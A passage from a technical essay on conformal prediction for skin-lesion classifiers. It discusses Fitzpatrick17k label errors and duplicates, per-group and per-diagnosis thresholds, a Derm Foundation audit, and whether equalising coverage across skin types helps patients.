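Groh and colleagues compared their annotators with one dermatologist on 312 images. Across all images, the annotators chose the same Fitzpatrick type as the dermatologist about 33% of the time and came within one type about 78% of the time. Exact agreement was lowest for types III and IV, at about 25%, and highest for type VI, at 59%, though the type VI figure is based on only 13 images.

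Copies of the same photograph should get the same skin-type label, so they provide a second test of the labels. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, found 1,425 pairs of nearly identical images in Fitzpatrick17k. The two labels differed in 803 pairs (56%), and by more than one type in 199 (14%). Some pairs had labels as far apart as I and V.

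Trained labellers also disagree on other scales. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used the ten-tone Monk scale on photographs of people in everyday settings. Its annotators, who had a ten-page protocol and reference images, agreed exactly 38.8% of the time and within one tone 88% of the time. It also cites dermatology studies in which exact agreement was below 40% on scales of six to eight tones. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), five photography experts in India and five in the United States labelled photographs on the Monk scale. The consensus label was within one point of the intended tone for 88.9% of images in India and 83.4% in the United States. A one-step error is smaller on a ten-point scale than on a six-point scale, so these results look somewhat better than those for Fitzpatrick17k, but the photographs were easier to judge than close-ups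 of diseased skin. *Skin Deep* (2023) reports that skin-tone labels are sensitive to the type of image, and *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) found that the same rater could label an image differently at different times.

Computing skin tone from the pixels avoids human disagreement but has other problems. The usual measure is the individual typology angle, which combines the average lightness *L*\* and yellowness *b*\* of the skin in a photograph:

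$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\!\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)\cdot\frac{180}{\pi}$$

A larger angle means lighter skin. When Groh and colleagues converted the angle to Fitzpatrick types with cut-offs adapted from earlier work, the result was within one type of the human label for 46% of their images. Masking out pixels that did not look like skin and fitting new cut-offs to the collection raised this to 70%. Since they fitted the new cut-offs to the same labels, the 70% is probably optimistic. Both lighting and the lesion itself can shift the angle.

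Newer software does better on the easier task of separating types I to IV from types V and VI. Bouzon, Magesk and colleagues tested this in *Enabling safe AI deployment*, using the clinic photographs of the Diverse Dermatology Images set. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The typology angle reached 0.23, an earlier network 0.65 and their own method 0.78. Their method, which finds a patch of healthy skin and then compares it with stored examples, still put about 18% of type V and VI images in the lighter group.

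The history of the Fitzpatrick scale adds to the case for replacing it with one made for skin tone. According to *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021), the scale was originally meant for choosing doses of ultraviolet treatment for people with white skin. Types V and VI were added in 1988. The scale at first relied on people's own reports of their skin, which an annotator with only a photograph doesn't have. The Monk scale is based on skin tone, which an annotator can see in the image, but a dark exposure or a yellow lamp can still change how the tone looks.

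Errors in skin-type labels weaken any coverage guarantee for a skin type. Suppose a developer sets a separate threshold for images labelled V or VI, aiming for 90% coverage, but a fifth of those images show lighter skin. If coverage is 98% for the patients with lighter skin and 88% for those with darker skin, coverage for the whole labelled group is exactly 90%. The calibration would look correct, while coverage for patients with dark skin would be two points below target.

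### Copies in training and calibration

Abhishek and colleagues searched for copies with software that turns each image into a list of numbers describing its content and measures how similar the lists are. Of the 1,425 pairs with similarity above 0.95, a human reviewer confirmed 1,402 as copies, and a second reviewer almost always agreed. The paired images differed in crop, resolution, mirroring, or use of flash. When the researchers extended the search to less similar images, they found 2,297 clusters of copies, mostly pairs.

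In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) audited the same collection using people instead of a similarity cut-off. Software proposed the closest match for each image, and medically knowledgeable crowd workers decided whether the two were near-duplicates. They report that near-duplicates make up 21% of the collection, in 2,389 groups. The two counts, 2,297 and 2,389, are close, which is good evidence that the duplication is real. The published group sizes add up to 5,625 images, or 34% of the collection. The 21% figure is lower, apparently because it counts 3,556 instances of duplication instead of every image involved.

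These copies cause trouble when a developer splits the collection at random. With 70% of the images in training, about 26% of the calibration images would have at least one near-copy there. The network has in effect already trained on those images, which pulls the threshold down. In the worst case, the sets contain the recorded diagnosis for every one of them. Coverage *x* on the other 74% then satisfies

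$$0.26 + 0.74\,x = 0.90, \qquad x \approx 0.865$$

Coverage for new patients would be about 86.5% instead of 90%, because their images have no copies in the training set. A test set from the same random split would not reveal this shortfall, since about 26% of its images also have copies in training and measured coverage would be 90%. Copies within the calibration set are less harmful and only reduce its effective size. Two copies of one photograph provide little more information than one, so coverage varies more between calibration sets than the Beta distribution predicts.

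Fitzpatrick17k also lacked a proper test set. Abhishek and colleagues point out that Groh and colleagues used the same images to choose the best point in training and to report the final accuracy, which inflated the reported accuracy. A similar problem arises in conformal prediction if a developer uses the calibration images to choose between networks or to decide when to stop training, because the scores of those images are then no longer comparable to those of new patients.

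To repair the collection, Abhishek and colleagues kept one image from each cluster whose labels agreed and deleted clusters with conflicting labels. They also removed pictures of plants, animals and X-rays. The cleaned collection, Fitzpatrick17k-C, has 11,394 images in a fixed split of 7,975 for training, 1,139 for validation and 2,280 for testing. They argue that copies had inflated earlier accuracy figures, mainly because accuracy on images verified by a dermatologist fell from 26.7% to 4.65% after cleaning. Copies alone are unlikely to explain such a large fall, because the network reached 24.05% on the random test part of the cleaned collection, and verified images ought to be easier. The cleaning is still worthwhile, and research teams can use the published split instead of making their own.

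The fixed split balances diagnoses across its parts, but it cannot keep each patient's images in one part because Fitzpatrick17k has no patient identifiers. HAM10000, the dermoscopic collection used in several earlier experiments, does have lesion identifiers, and its 10,015 images show only 7,470 lesions. DermaMNIST, a popular miniature version of HAM10000, was split without using these identifiers, so about 13% of lesions ended up in more than one part. Abhishek and colleagues also found 18 pairs in which two images of one lesion had different identifiers, so searching for copies is useful even when identifiers exist.

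### Wrong captions

For the same audit, Gröger and colleagues collected 496,377 yes-or-no judgements from 933 crowd workers, about ten per item, through an app that pays small prizes for accuracy. The workers answered separate questions about duplicate images, irrelevant images and wrong diagnoses. A statistical model then estimated how reliable each worker was and how clear-cut each item was, which gave more reliable workers more weight than a majority vote would.

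For diagnoses, the crowd judged whether the label was "clearly wrong". A label that was probably incorrect, but could be right under special circumstances, did not count as an error. Even under this cautious rule, the crowd marked 5,346 images, or 32% of the collection, as wrongly labelled. Another 613 images, or 4%, did not belong in a skin collection because they showed things like laboratory equipment or diagrams, or were too blurred to use.

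Three dermatologists then answered each question for 400 items. Gröger and colleagues report the dermatologists' agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance; a common minimum is 0.667. Alpha was 0.91 for copies, 0.60 for irrelevant pictures and 0.42 for wrong labels. The crowd matched the dermatologists' majority on 96% of items for both copies and irrelevant pictures, but on 67% for wrong labels.

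The 32% figure is doubtful. By majority vote, the dermatologists called only 33 of the 400 labels (about 8%) clearly wrong. The sample covered the whole range of the crowd's estimates, so at least 80 labels should have been wrong if the crowd was right. Crowd workers may have marked atypical photographs as errors. In the first dermatologist's check, 31% of the images were not clearly diagnostic of their label, but only 3.4% had the wrong label.

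For a conformal system, the exact rate matters a lot, because wrong captions count towards the coverage target like any others. Let *e* be the share of wrong captions, and suppose that the prediction sets contain 70% of those. For coverage of all captions to be 90%, coverage *x* on the correctly captioned images must satisfy

$$0.70\,e + (1-e)\,x = 0.90$$

| Estimated share of wrong captions | Who judged | Coverage needed on correct captions |
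|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | Two dermatologists, 504 images | 90.7% |
| 8% | Three dermatologists, 400 images | 91.7% |
| 32% | Crowd workers, whole collection | 99.4% |

In the last row, a developer who asks for a miscoverage level of 10% in effect gets 0.6% on the correctly labelled images, and the prediction sets grow accordingly. Even if the sets contained every correct caption, they would still need to contain 69% of the wrong ones to reach the target. A clinician would then get long sets, with some diagnoses included only to match wrong captions. With an error rate of 3.4% or 8%, the effect is small.

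Irrelevant pictures among the calibration images can also make the prediction sets larger. If 4% of the images are irrelevant and the sets miss the label on all of them, coverage of the real skin photographs has to be about 93.8% for overall coverage to reach 90%.

These calculations assume that the classifier gives wrong captions low probabilities, which may be false because it was trained on captions from the same atlases. If an atlas regularly gives one disease the name of another, the classifier learns the wrong name and includes it in the prediction set, possibly without the correct diagnosis. Measured coverage would still be 90%, because it is measured against the captions. It therefore can't show whether caption errors are random, which makes the prediction sets too large, or systematic, which can hide missed diagnoses.

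Software can find copies in an image collection but cannot yet reliably find wrong labels. In Gröger and colleagues' tests, the best method for ranking likely copies had an AUROC of 0.92, while the best method for wrong labels reached 0.58, little better than chance. Finding wrong diagnoses still requires dermatologists, preferably several.

### When dermatologists disagree

For many skin conditions, even careful experts can disagree on the label. A common solution is to record only the label with the most votes. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) argues that this discards the disagreement, so the calibrated prediction sets are too small.

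Their method uses all the opinions to compute a probability for each diagnosis. A dermatologist's first choice gets a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, and diagnoses that share a place also share its weight. Suppose three dermatologists look at the spot on the cheek. One lists basal cell carcinoma and then squamous cell carcinoma, another lists only basal cell carcinoma, and the last lists squamous cell carcinoma and then seborrheic keratosis. The weights are 2 for basal cell carcinoma, 1.5 for squamous cell carcinoma and 0.5 for seborrheic keratosis, and dividing by their sum gives 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. A vote would record only basal cell carcinoma, so a prediction set with that one diagnosis would count as fully correct, even though it covers only half of the probability computed from the opinions.

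For each calibration image, the developer then draws a diagnosis at random with these probabilities and computes its nonconformity score. Drawing several times per image makes the threshold depend less on chance. With 19 images and ten draws each, there are 190 scores, and the threshold for a 90% target is the 180th smallest.

The usual proof guarantees that the sets reach 90% coverage of diagnoses drawn from the experts' opinions when each image gets one draw. Using several draws makes the scores from the same image dependent, which lowers the guaranteed minimum to 80%, though coverage stayed near the target in practice. Stutz and colleagues also give a version with a stronger guarantee, which uses some of the calibration images for an extra correction.

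The method was tested on 1,949 dermatology cases with up to six photographs each and 419 possible conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the likely diagnoses in each case. The coverage target was 73%, to match the classifier, whose top three diagnoses included the voted label 72.6% of the time. When the method was calibrated on voted labels, the prediction sets covered only 62% of the dermatologists' opinions. Calibrating on ten labels per case, drawn from the dermatologists' opinions, raised coverage to 73%, averaged over 100 random splits, and increased the average set size from 2.66 diagnoses to 4.57. In one case, the sets calibrated on voted labels left out a melanoma that some dermatologists had listed.

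The prediction sets are larger because they show disagreement that already existed, and the larger size seems worthwhile when melanoma is possible. However, a target of 73% is low for a clinic, and the larger sets cover dermatologists' opinions, which a biopsy might contradict. The method also needs several ranked opinions for each image. Fitzpatrick17k has one caption per photograph, and the CleanPatrick judgements mark a caption as wrong without giving a better diagnosis, so neither can supply the probabilities.

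### A checklist for calibration images

Fitzpatrick17k is useful for comparing methods, but a clinic needs its own calibration images. Four requirements follow from the faults above.

1. Use biopsy results for suspected cancers. For conditions that doctors diagnose by eye, keep the ranked opinions of several dermatologists. The set should not consist only of biopsied lesions, because doctors biopsy what looks suspicious and the clinic will also see many ordinary moles. Follow-up visits can confirm that some of those are harmless.

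2. Split the images by patient before training starts, so that all photographs of one person are in the same part. Then search for copies across the parts, since identifiers can be wrong. Using one image per patient for calibration also avoids counting the same lesion several times.

3. Record skin type at the visit, when someone can ask how the patient's skin reacts to the sun. Record skin tone separately, on a scale made for it and under consistent lighting, and have two people do it for at least a sample of patients to see how often they disagree.

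4. Count the cases in each group that will get its own threshold. At the rates in Fitzpatrick17k, finding even 100 malignant lesions on type VI skin would take about 27,000 photographs, so a clinic has to seek out such cases deliberately. Doing so changes the mix of patients in the calibration set. Separate thresholds can cope with that, but a single threshold for everyone would no longer match the patients who come through the door.

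## Checking and equalising coverage across skin types and diagnoses

Prediction sets that contain the recorded diagnosis for 90% of all patients can still do badly for one group. In the clinic that Mehrtens and colleagues imagined, an average of 90.5% hid coverage of 62% for one patient in 20. A group can do even worse. Suppose a group makes up a share π of all patients and overall coverage is exactly 1 − α. Coverage in the group is lowest if every miss falls inside it, so

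$$\text{coverage in the group} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

At α = 10%, a group with half of the patients has coverage of at least 80%, and a group with a fifth of them has at least 50%. For a group with a tenth or less, the lower limit is zero. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent limit in a study of Alzheimer's disease. In Fitzpatrick17k, type V skin accounts for 9% of the images and type VI for 4%, so average coverage of 90% doesn't guarantee any minimum coverage for either type.

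Coverage with a common threshold is likely to be lower on dark skin if the classifier is less accurate there. In 2022, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues tested classifiers on Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of clinic photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. Kaur and colleagues report that performance differed across skin tones and was worse on uncommon diseases. Those classifiers are old, but it is hard to say how much has changed. A 2025 audit of a newer model, Google's Derm Foundation, gives results by age, sex and diagnosis but not by Fitzpatrick type.

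### One threshold per skin type, or per diagnosis

The standard remedy is group-wise calibration, which fixes a separate threshold for each group. It leaves the classifier alone and changes only the last step:

1. Sort the calibration images by skin type.
2. Within each type, compute the nonconformity score of every recorded diagnosis. Take the score in position ⌈(*n<sub>g</sub>* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as that type's threshold, where *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of calibration images of that type.
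3. For a new patient, look up the skin type and build the prediction set with its threshold.

The earlier proof now applies within each group. Coverage for type VI is at least 90% if new patients with type VI skin are exchangeable with the calibration patients who have it. Lu and colleagues applied this to adaptive prediction sets (APS). Their printed algorithm calculates the threshold from the total number of calibration images, but the guarantee requires the number in the group.

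Suppose the 19 calibration scores from the earlier example, which gave a threshold of 0.80, all came from patients with light skin, and 19 images of dark skin give a threshold of 0.90. A diagnosis then needs a probability of at least 0.20 to enter the prediction set of a patient with light skin, but only 0.10 for a patient with dark skin. The set for the spot on the cheek would contain the two carcinomas, as before, if the patient had light skin, and would also include seborrheic keratosis, which had a probability of 0.13, if the patient had dark skin. A wrong skin-type label would give the patient the wrong threshold, which is a concern when annotators disagree as often as they did on Fitzpatrick17k.

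Class-wise calibration is the same procedure with diagnoses as the groups. The only difference is that nobody knows a new patient's diagnosis in advance, so the program compares each candidate diagnosis with its own threshold:

$$\text{set}(x)=\{\,y : s(x,y)\le \hat q_y\,\}$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0.70 for basal cell carcinoma, 0.85 for squamous cell carcinoma, 0.75 for seborrheic keratosis and 0.98 for melanoma, and that the classifier gives the spot on the cheek a 3% probability of melanoma. The scores, in the same order, are 0.49, 0.73, 0.87 and 0.97. The prediction set contains both carcinomas and melanoma but leaves out the keratosis, even though the classifier gives it a higher probability than melanoma. Melanoma is included because the classifier gave some melanomas in the calibration set probabilities about as low as this one.

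At least 90% of patients whose recorded diagnosis is melanoma will get a prediction set that includes it. For a skin clinic, this is probably more useful than 90% coverage overall, particularly since a single threshold left melanoma below target in Mehrtens and colleagues' experiment. However, a disease the classifier recognises poorly will appear in the sets of many patients who do not have it.

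### How many cases each threshold needs

A finite threshold needs at least ⌈1/α⌉ − 1 calibration cases, and with group-wise or class-wise calibration each group or class needs that many. The table gives the minimum number of calibration cases for the 114 diagnoses and six skin types of Fitzpatrick17k, assuming the cases are spread evenly.

| Miscoverage level | Cases per group | Six skin types | 114 diagnoses | Each diagnosis on each skin type |
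|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 54 | 1,026 | 6,156 |
| 5% | 19 | 114 | 2,166 | 12,996 |
| 1% | 99 | 594 | 11,286 | 67,716 |

Real collections have far more images of some conditions than others. The rarest condition in Fitzpatrick17k has 53 images. If a developer sets aside 15% of the collection for calibration, about eight of those 53 are calibration images, but a finite threshold at α = 10% requires at least nine. The threshold for that condition is then infinite, and the condition appears in every patient's prediction set.

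Nine cases are also far too few to set a reliable threshold, because the threshold is then the largest score, and one unusual photograph can determine it. The standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets is about 9 percentage points with nine cases, compared with 3 points with 100.

Zhong and colleagues found that separate thresholds, which are meant to protect small groups, can sharply reduce their coverage. They forecast markers of Alzheimer's disease and used conformal prediction to put a band around each forecast, which works like a prediction set for numbers. Where a group had too few calibration patients for a finite threshold, they used the group's largest score instead. Coverage is then *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of calibration patients in the group, or 83% with five patients and 50% with one. Their cohort had 400 patients, with about 73 used for calibration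 in each round, and only a few of those carried two copies of the main risk gene. At a 95% target, coverage for this group was 95.6% with a single threshold for everyone and 57.8% with separate thresholds.

To repair this, they pool the calibration scores from all ten rounds, which gives each group more cases, and keep each group's band at least as wide as the whole cohort's. Coverage for the gene carriers rose to 93.3%, with bands about a third wider than those from the single threshold. Both steps should also work for skin images.

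A single threshold is too low for a group whose cases are harder than average, and adding more patients in the same proportions does not fix this. Closing the coverage gap requires a different threshold or a classifier that does better on the group.

Another option for rare diagnoses is to share thresholds. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Ding and colleagues that sorts diagnoses into clusters and sets one threshold per cluster, ideally grouping diagnoses that are about equally hard for the classifier. The threshold for a rare condition can then be set using calibration images from its whole cluster. The coverage guarantee applies to each cluster as a whole, so a disease within it can still be poorly covered, as can happen with an overall average. It therefore seems wise to collect enough melanoma cases to give melanoma its own threshold, and to use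 clusters for the many rare inflammatory conditions.

### Equal coverage by skin type on Fitzpatrick17k

Lu and colleagues ran an early test of group-wise calibration on skin images. They trained an 18-layer network on all 114 diagnoses of Fitzpatrick17k, averaged the results over five training runs, and compared five ways of making prediction sets. The "naive" method adds diagnoses from most to least probable until their total probability reaches 1 − α, with no calibration. The others were APS, its regularized version RAPS, and group-wise versions of both, with a separate threshold for each skin type.

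For each method, they measured the disparity between skin types in coverage and in average set size:

| Method | Coverage disparity, α = 10% | Set-size disparity, α = 10% | Coverage disparity, α = 50% | Set-size disparity, α = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.026 | 3.9 | 0.080 | 0.2 |
| APS | 0.026 | 3.5 | 0.059 | 1.4 |
| RAPS | 0.026 | 3.6 | 0.057 | 1.3 |
| Group-wise APS | 0.024 | 9.7 | 0.045 | 2.8 |
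| Group-wise RAPS | 0.022 | 9.1 | 0.039 | 2.7 |

Lu and colleagues describe disparity as the average difference between pairs of skin types, but their printed formula adds up the differences over all pairs and divides by the number of skin types. Six skin types form 15 pairs, so the formula gives 2.5 times the true average. If they computed the table this way, the average difference in coverage at α = 10% was about 1 percentage point for both APS and group-wise APS, and the average difference in set size rose from 1.4 diagnoses with APS to 3.9 with group-wise APS. The comparison between methods is the same under either formula.

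At α = 10%, group-wise calibration reduced an already small coverage gap by less than a tenth and nearly tripled the difference in set size. A gap of 1 point is hard to improve on, because a threshold based on 100 images can easily miss its target by 3 points. Group-wise calibration did more at α = 50%, where the gap was larger, but 50% coverage is too low for clinical use.

The longest sets went to patients with type I and type VI skin. Lu and colleagues interpret this as real uncertainty, suggesting that lesions on light skin are more often malignant and that type VI makes up only about 4% of the collection. The second reason is plausible, since the network had few such images to learn from, but it means that patients with the darkest skin get longer sets because of a gap in the data. Some of the difference may also be noise. Most of the 114 diagnoses have tiny probabilities, so a small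 error in an APS threshold near 1 can add many diagnoses to the set.

They also found that set size tracked the classifier's uncertainty a little less closely after group-wise calibration. Its rank correlation with entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fell from 0.81 to 0.77. They take this as a sign that the sets adapt better to each group, but using different thresholds tends to lower the correlation whether the thresholds are good or bad, because two images with identical probabilities can then get sets of different sizes.

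Lu and colleagues also interviewed four clinicians and used the interviews to define two scores for cancer. They treated 11 of the 114 diagnoses as malignant.

- The **rule-in** score uses only the malignant images. A set counts as correct if it contains the recorded diagnosis, so this is coverage among cancers.
- The **rule-out** score uses only the other images. A set counts as correct if it contains none of the 11 malignant diagnoses, so this is the share of patients without cancer whose sets are free of cancer.

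At α = 10%, all the methods did about equally well on the rule-in and rule-out scores, but neither score is quite what a clinic needs. The rule-in score counts a basal cell carcinoma as missed if the set lists only squamous cell carcinoma, although a doctor would probably biopsy the lesion anyway. A program that never listed a cancer would have a perfect rule-out score. The proportion of patients with cancer among those whose sets list no cancer is more important, and neither score shows it directly. For example, if 300 patients without cancer and six with cancer get such sets, about 2% of the patients whom the system would clear have cancer.

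Kaur and colleagues used the same kind of network, with 70% of the collection for training and the rest split evenly between calibration and testing. They repeated the calibration-test split ten times. The prediction sets had to include an average of 27.3 of the 114 diagnoses to reach 90% coverage. A set this long rules out three quarters of the list but does not help much with treatment. A system that answered only when its set contained a single diagnosis would answer few cases.

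The gap for each skin type was the distance between its coverage and 90%, averaged over seven groups, the six types and "unknown". The gap for the 114 diagnoses was calculated in the same way.

| Method | Average set size | Gap across skin types | Lowest coverage of any skin type | Gap across diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 27.3 | 1.9 points | 86% | 7.7 points |
| One threshold per skin type | 27.5 | 1.8 points | 86% | 7.6 points |
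| Trust-score method | 30.2 | 1.7 points | 87% | 7.5 points |

Chance explains a good part of these gaps. The test set has only about 96 images of type VI skin and 85 of unknown type. Even if true coverage were exactly 90% in every group, test groups of these sizes would produce an average gap of about 1.6 points, so the measured 1.9 points is weak evidence of a real difference between skin types. Each diagnosis has about 22 test images on average, so chance alone would produce a gap of about 5 points across diagnoses. The measured gap of 7 to 8 points is larger, which suggests that some diagnoses really have low coverage.

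On this collection, the average coverage gap between diagnoses looks like a bigger problem than the gap between skin types. Zhong and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Alzheimer's disease. With a single threshold, coverage averaged 6.1 points below target for patients at high clinical risk, but was on target on average for groups defined by sex, age, education or race. Skin types are still worth checking because the lowest coverage for any skin type was 86%, and Fitzpatrick17k has too few images of the darkest skin to rule out a gap of several points. The random split also lets copies of one photograph fall on both sides, which probably makes all the results look better than they would on new patients.

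### Calibrating on difficulty instead of skin type

The trust-score method in the table takes a different approach. It uses no skin-type labels and tries to find the images on which the classifier is likely to be wrong. Kaur and colleagues had found that misclassified images lose coverage as the classifier's confidence rises, so they wanted a threshold that depends on how far that confidence deserves belief. For each image, they compute a trust score:

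$$\text{trust}=\frac{\text{distance to the nearest training image of any other diagnosis}}{\text{distance to the nearest training image of the predicted diagnosis}}$$

The distances are between the lists of numbers the network computes just before its final layer. A high trust score means the image lies close to known examples of the predicted diagnosis. If the classifier predicts melanoma with 95% confidence but the nearest training image is a mole, the trust score is below 1. The method then fits the threshold as a smooth function of confidence and trust, so that images with high confidence but low trust get a higher threshold and a larger set.

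This method made coverage more even on large collections of everyday photographs. On skin images, it changed the coverage gap between skin types by 0.15 points, which is about the size of the statistical error, and added about three diagnoses to the average prediction set. The main argument for using it on Fitzpatrick17k is that it doesn't need skin-type labels, which are often wrong.

Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, had already tried a related idea. They call an image atypical if it is unlike the training images of every class:

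$$a(x) = -\max_y \log P(x \mid y)$$

To estimate this, they fit a bell-shaped distribution to the network's internal numbers for each class. They found that networks are less accurate and more overconfident on atypical images. A single temperature therefore cannot suit typical and atypical images equally well. Their alternative adjusts the probabilities as follows, up to a constant that makes them add up to 1:

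$$\log p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) = \phi(a(x))\,\log p(y\mid x) + S_y$$

Here φ is a quadratic function of atypicality that replaces a fixed temperature, and *S<sub>y</sub>* is a correction for each class, which tends to be larger for rare classes. The correction can change which diagnosis ranks first, so the method can change accuracy as well as confidence.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the new method on Fitzpatrick17k, with the 114 diagnoses grouped into nine broad categories. They compared it with ordinary temperature scaling and with temperature scaling fitted separately to each skin-type group. The new method's accuracy was 69% even in its worst group, compared with 63% in the best group under either form of temperature scaling. Its calibration error in the worst group was 7.2%, close to the best group's 6.2% under the other methods. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that separate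 temperatures did poorly because some groups had few calibration images. Types V and VI together had 555, compared with 1,950 for types I and II.

This is probability calibration, which does not guarantee coverage. A more accurate classifier should give smaller prediction sets, but their main tests of prediction sets used everyday photographs from ImageNet. They grouped images by confidence and atypicality and gave each group its own threshold, aiming for 95% coverage. Standard APS and RAPS undercovered atypical and low-confidence images, and the group thresholds improved coverage for those images. The average set shrank from 21.3 categories to 15.6 with APS but grew from 4.2 to 9.1 with RAPS. It would be useful to know whether group thresholds also help on skin images, where atypical images may often come from patients with dark skin or rare diseases.

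### An audit of Google's Derm Foundation

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards. Dermatology now has foundation models, which are large networks trained once on many images for others to reuse. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, published in December 2025, examines one of them, Google's Derm Foundation. For each of two image collections, the researchers used it to turn every image into a list of numbers and trained a small classifier on those lists. They chose the collections partly to compare patients of different ethnicity.

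| | ISIC 2019 | ASAN |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Mostly white | Asian |
| Images | 23,254 dermoscopic | 12,209 clinical |
| Diagnoses | 8 | 12 |
| Calibration images | 1,488 | 985 |
| Test images | 4,654 | 1,274 |
| Accuracy | 70.3% | 68.8% |

The similar accuracies are weak evidence about the effect of ethnicity, because the collections also differ in image type and in the diagnoses they include. Accuracy on single diseases differed much more. For melanoma, it was 64% on ISIC and 86% on ASAN. The researchers also trained one classifier on both collections, using six diagnoses that they share. It correctly classified 71% of the basal cell carcinomas in ISIC but only 36% of those in ASAN, and 21% of the squamous cell carcinomas in ISIC but 64% of those in ASAN. Its overall accuracy differed much less, at 72% on ISIC and 65% on ASAN.

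The prediction sets used a single threshold and a coverage target of only 80%, which allows one set in five to miss the recorded diagnosis. Most sets for ISIC contained one or two diagnoses, partly because the target was low, and overall coverage matched the target closely. In one example, the set for a dermatofibroma, a harmless growth, contained two carcinomas and actinic keratosis, a precancerous lesion, but not dermatofibroma.

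To compare ages and sexes, they counted how often the recorded diagnosis was among the two most probable ones in the set. For ISIC, the figure was between 80% and 100% for every diagnosis, in men and women and in three age bands. For ASAN, which has no data on age or sex, it was roughly 70% to 90%. These ranges are wide enough to contain a large gap between groups, and the measure is stricter than coverage because it ignores any diagnoses after the second. The audit did not try separate thresholds. It is a reasonable first check of a foundation model, but it does not show that coverage is equal across any groups, least of all skin tones.

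### When equal coverage means longer lists

If a classifier does worse on dark skin, using group-wise calibration to bring every group to 90% coverage gives patients with dark skin longer prediction sets. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, argue that this can make outcomes less equal. They reason that people who use prediction sets benefit mainly from short ones. Equalising coverage lengthens the sets for the group on which the classifier does worse and shortens them for the group on which it does better, so the second group gets most of the benefit.

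They tested this in randomised experiments with 600 paid volunteers and three tasks. Participants guessed a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, guessed an occupation from a short biography, or identified the emotion in a voice recording. Each person did 20 practice trials and then 50 real ones, either without help or with prediction sets targeting 90% coverage. For each group of people in the data, Cresswell and colleagues measured how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer. They then divided the largest gain by the smallest, so a ratio of 1 means every group benefited equally.

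| Task (groups) | Threshold | Coverage gap | Set-size gap | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph (age) | One for all | 11.4 points | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | One per group | 2.6 points | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biography (sex) | One for all | 2.7 points | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | One per group | 0.0 points | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Voice (sex) | One for all | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| | One per group | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 1.28 |

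In all three tasks, using a separate threshold for each group made coverage more equal but widened the differences in benefit between groups. For photographs of older people, volunteers with group-wise sets had 9% lower odds of a correct answer than those with no help, although this difference was not statistically significant. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set size or the share of sets with a single label instead.

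Liu, Cresswell and colleagues used language models in place of the volunteers to extend the comparison to five conformal methods and four tasks. Methods with a small gap in set size again tended to give more equal benefits, while methods with a small gap in coverage gave less equal ones. The team advises against separate thresholds for demographic groups and recommends setting thresholds for clusters of labels, which did well on both usefulness and equality. Too many clusters widened the set-size gap again, and in the biography and voice tasks the gap was smallest with two.

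This evidence is weaker than that from the volunteer experiments. Each trend line is based on five methods, and the results with language models matched those with people on which of two methods was less equal, but not on how much less equal it was. In the voice task, the ratio for separate thresholds was 1.28 with people and 1.79 with a language model.

The argument is a good reason to check set sizes as well as coverage, but I would not apply its recommendation directly to a skin clinic.

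In the experiments, every wrong answer counted the same, and the volunteers always had to choose an answer. In a clinic, a set that leaves out a melanoma can do far more harm than a set that includes an unnecessary diagnosis.

Equalising coverage also shifts misses between groups. Suppose a clinic sees 900 patients with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin, and a single threshold gives 92% coverage for the first group and 72% for the second. The prediction sets miss the recorded diagnosis for 72 patients with lighter skin and 28 with darker skin, 100 in all. With a separate threshold for each group, set to give 90% coverage, they miss 90 and 10, which is still 100. The miss rate falls from 28% to 10% for patients with darker skin and rises from 8% to 10% for patients with lighter skin. Equalising set sizes instead could leave the miss rate for patients with darker skin at 28% or raise it.

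Unlike the volunteers, a clinic that defers uncertain cases can send a patient with a long list of possible diagnoses to a clinician. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Tasar to answer only when the prediction set contains one diagnosis and to compare how often each group is deferred. If 30% of patients with light skin and 60% of those with dark skin are deferred, the second group gets more expert attention but may wait longer for an answer. Whether this benefits them depends on how quickly clinicians can see them and how accurately those clinicians diagnose lesions on dark skin.

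In Zhong and colleagues' data, a single threshold undercovered the sickest patients, which is a medical reason to use separate thresholds. Their floor also suggests a compromise. The clinic in the example could keep the single threshold for patients with lighter skin and raise it only for those with darker skin. The sets would then miss 82 patients, 72 with lighter skin and 10 with darker skin. No lists would get shorter, and only patients in the group with low coverage would get longer ones.

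Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, propose a different standard: a person's prediction set should stay the same if only a protected attribute, such as sex, had been different. They compute the nonconformity score for each value of the attribute and combine the results. For a skin photograph, this would require knowing how the same lesion would look on a different skin type, which is much harder than changing an entry in a table.

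No threshold can give both high coverage and short lists for a group that the classifier handles poorly. Achieving both requires a classifier that works better on that group, which usually means training on more images of dark skin and of the diseases that the classifier confuses. Until then, a developer should publish coverage, average set size and the share of singletons for each skin type and each cancer, along with the number of cases behind each figure.

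## Setting the rule that sends a case to a clinician

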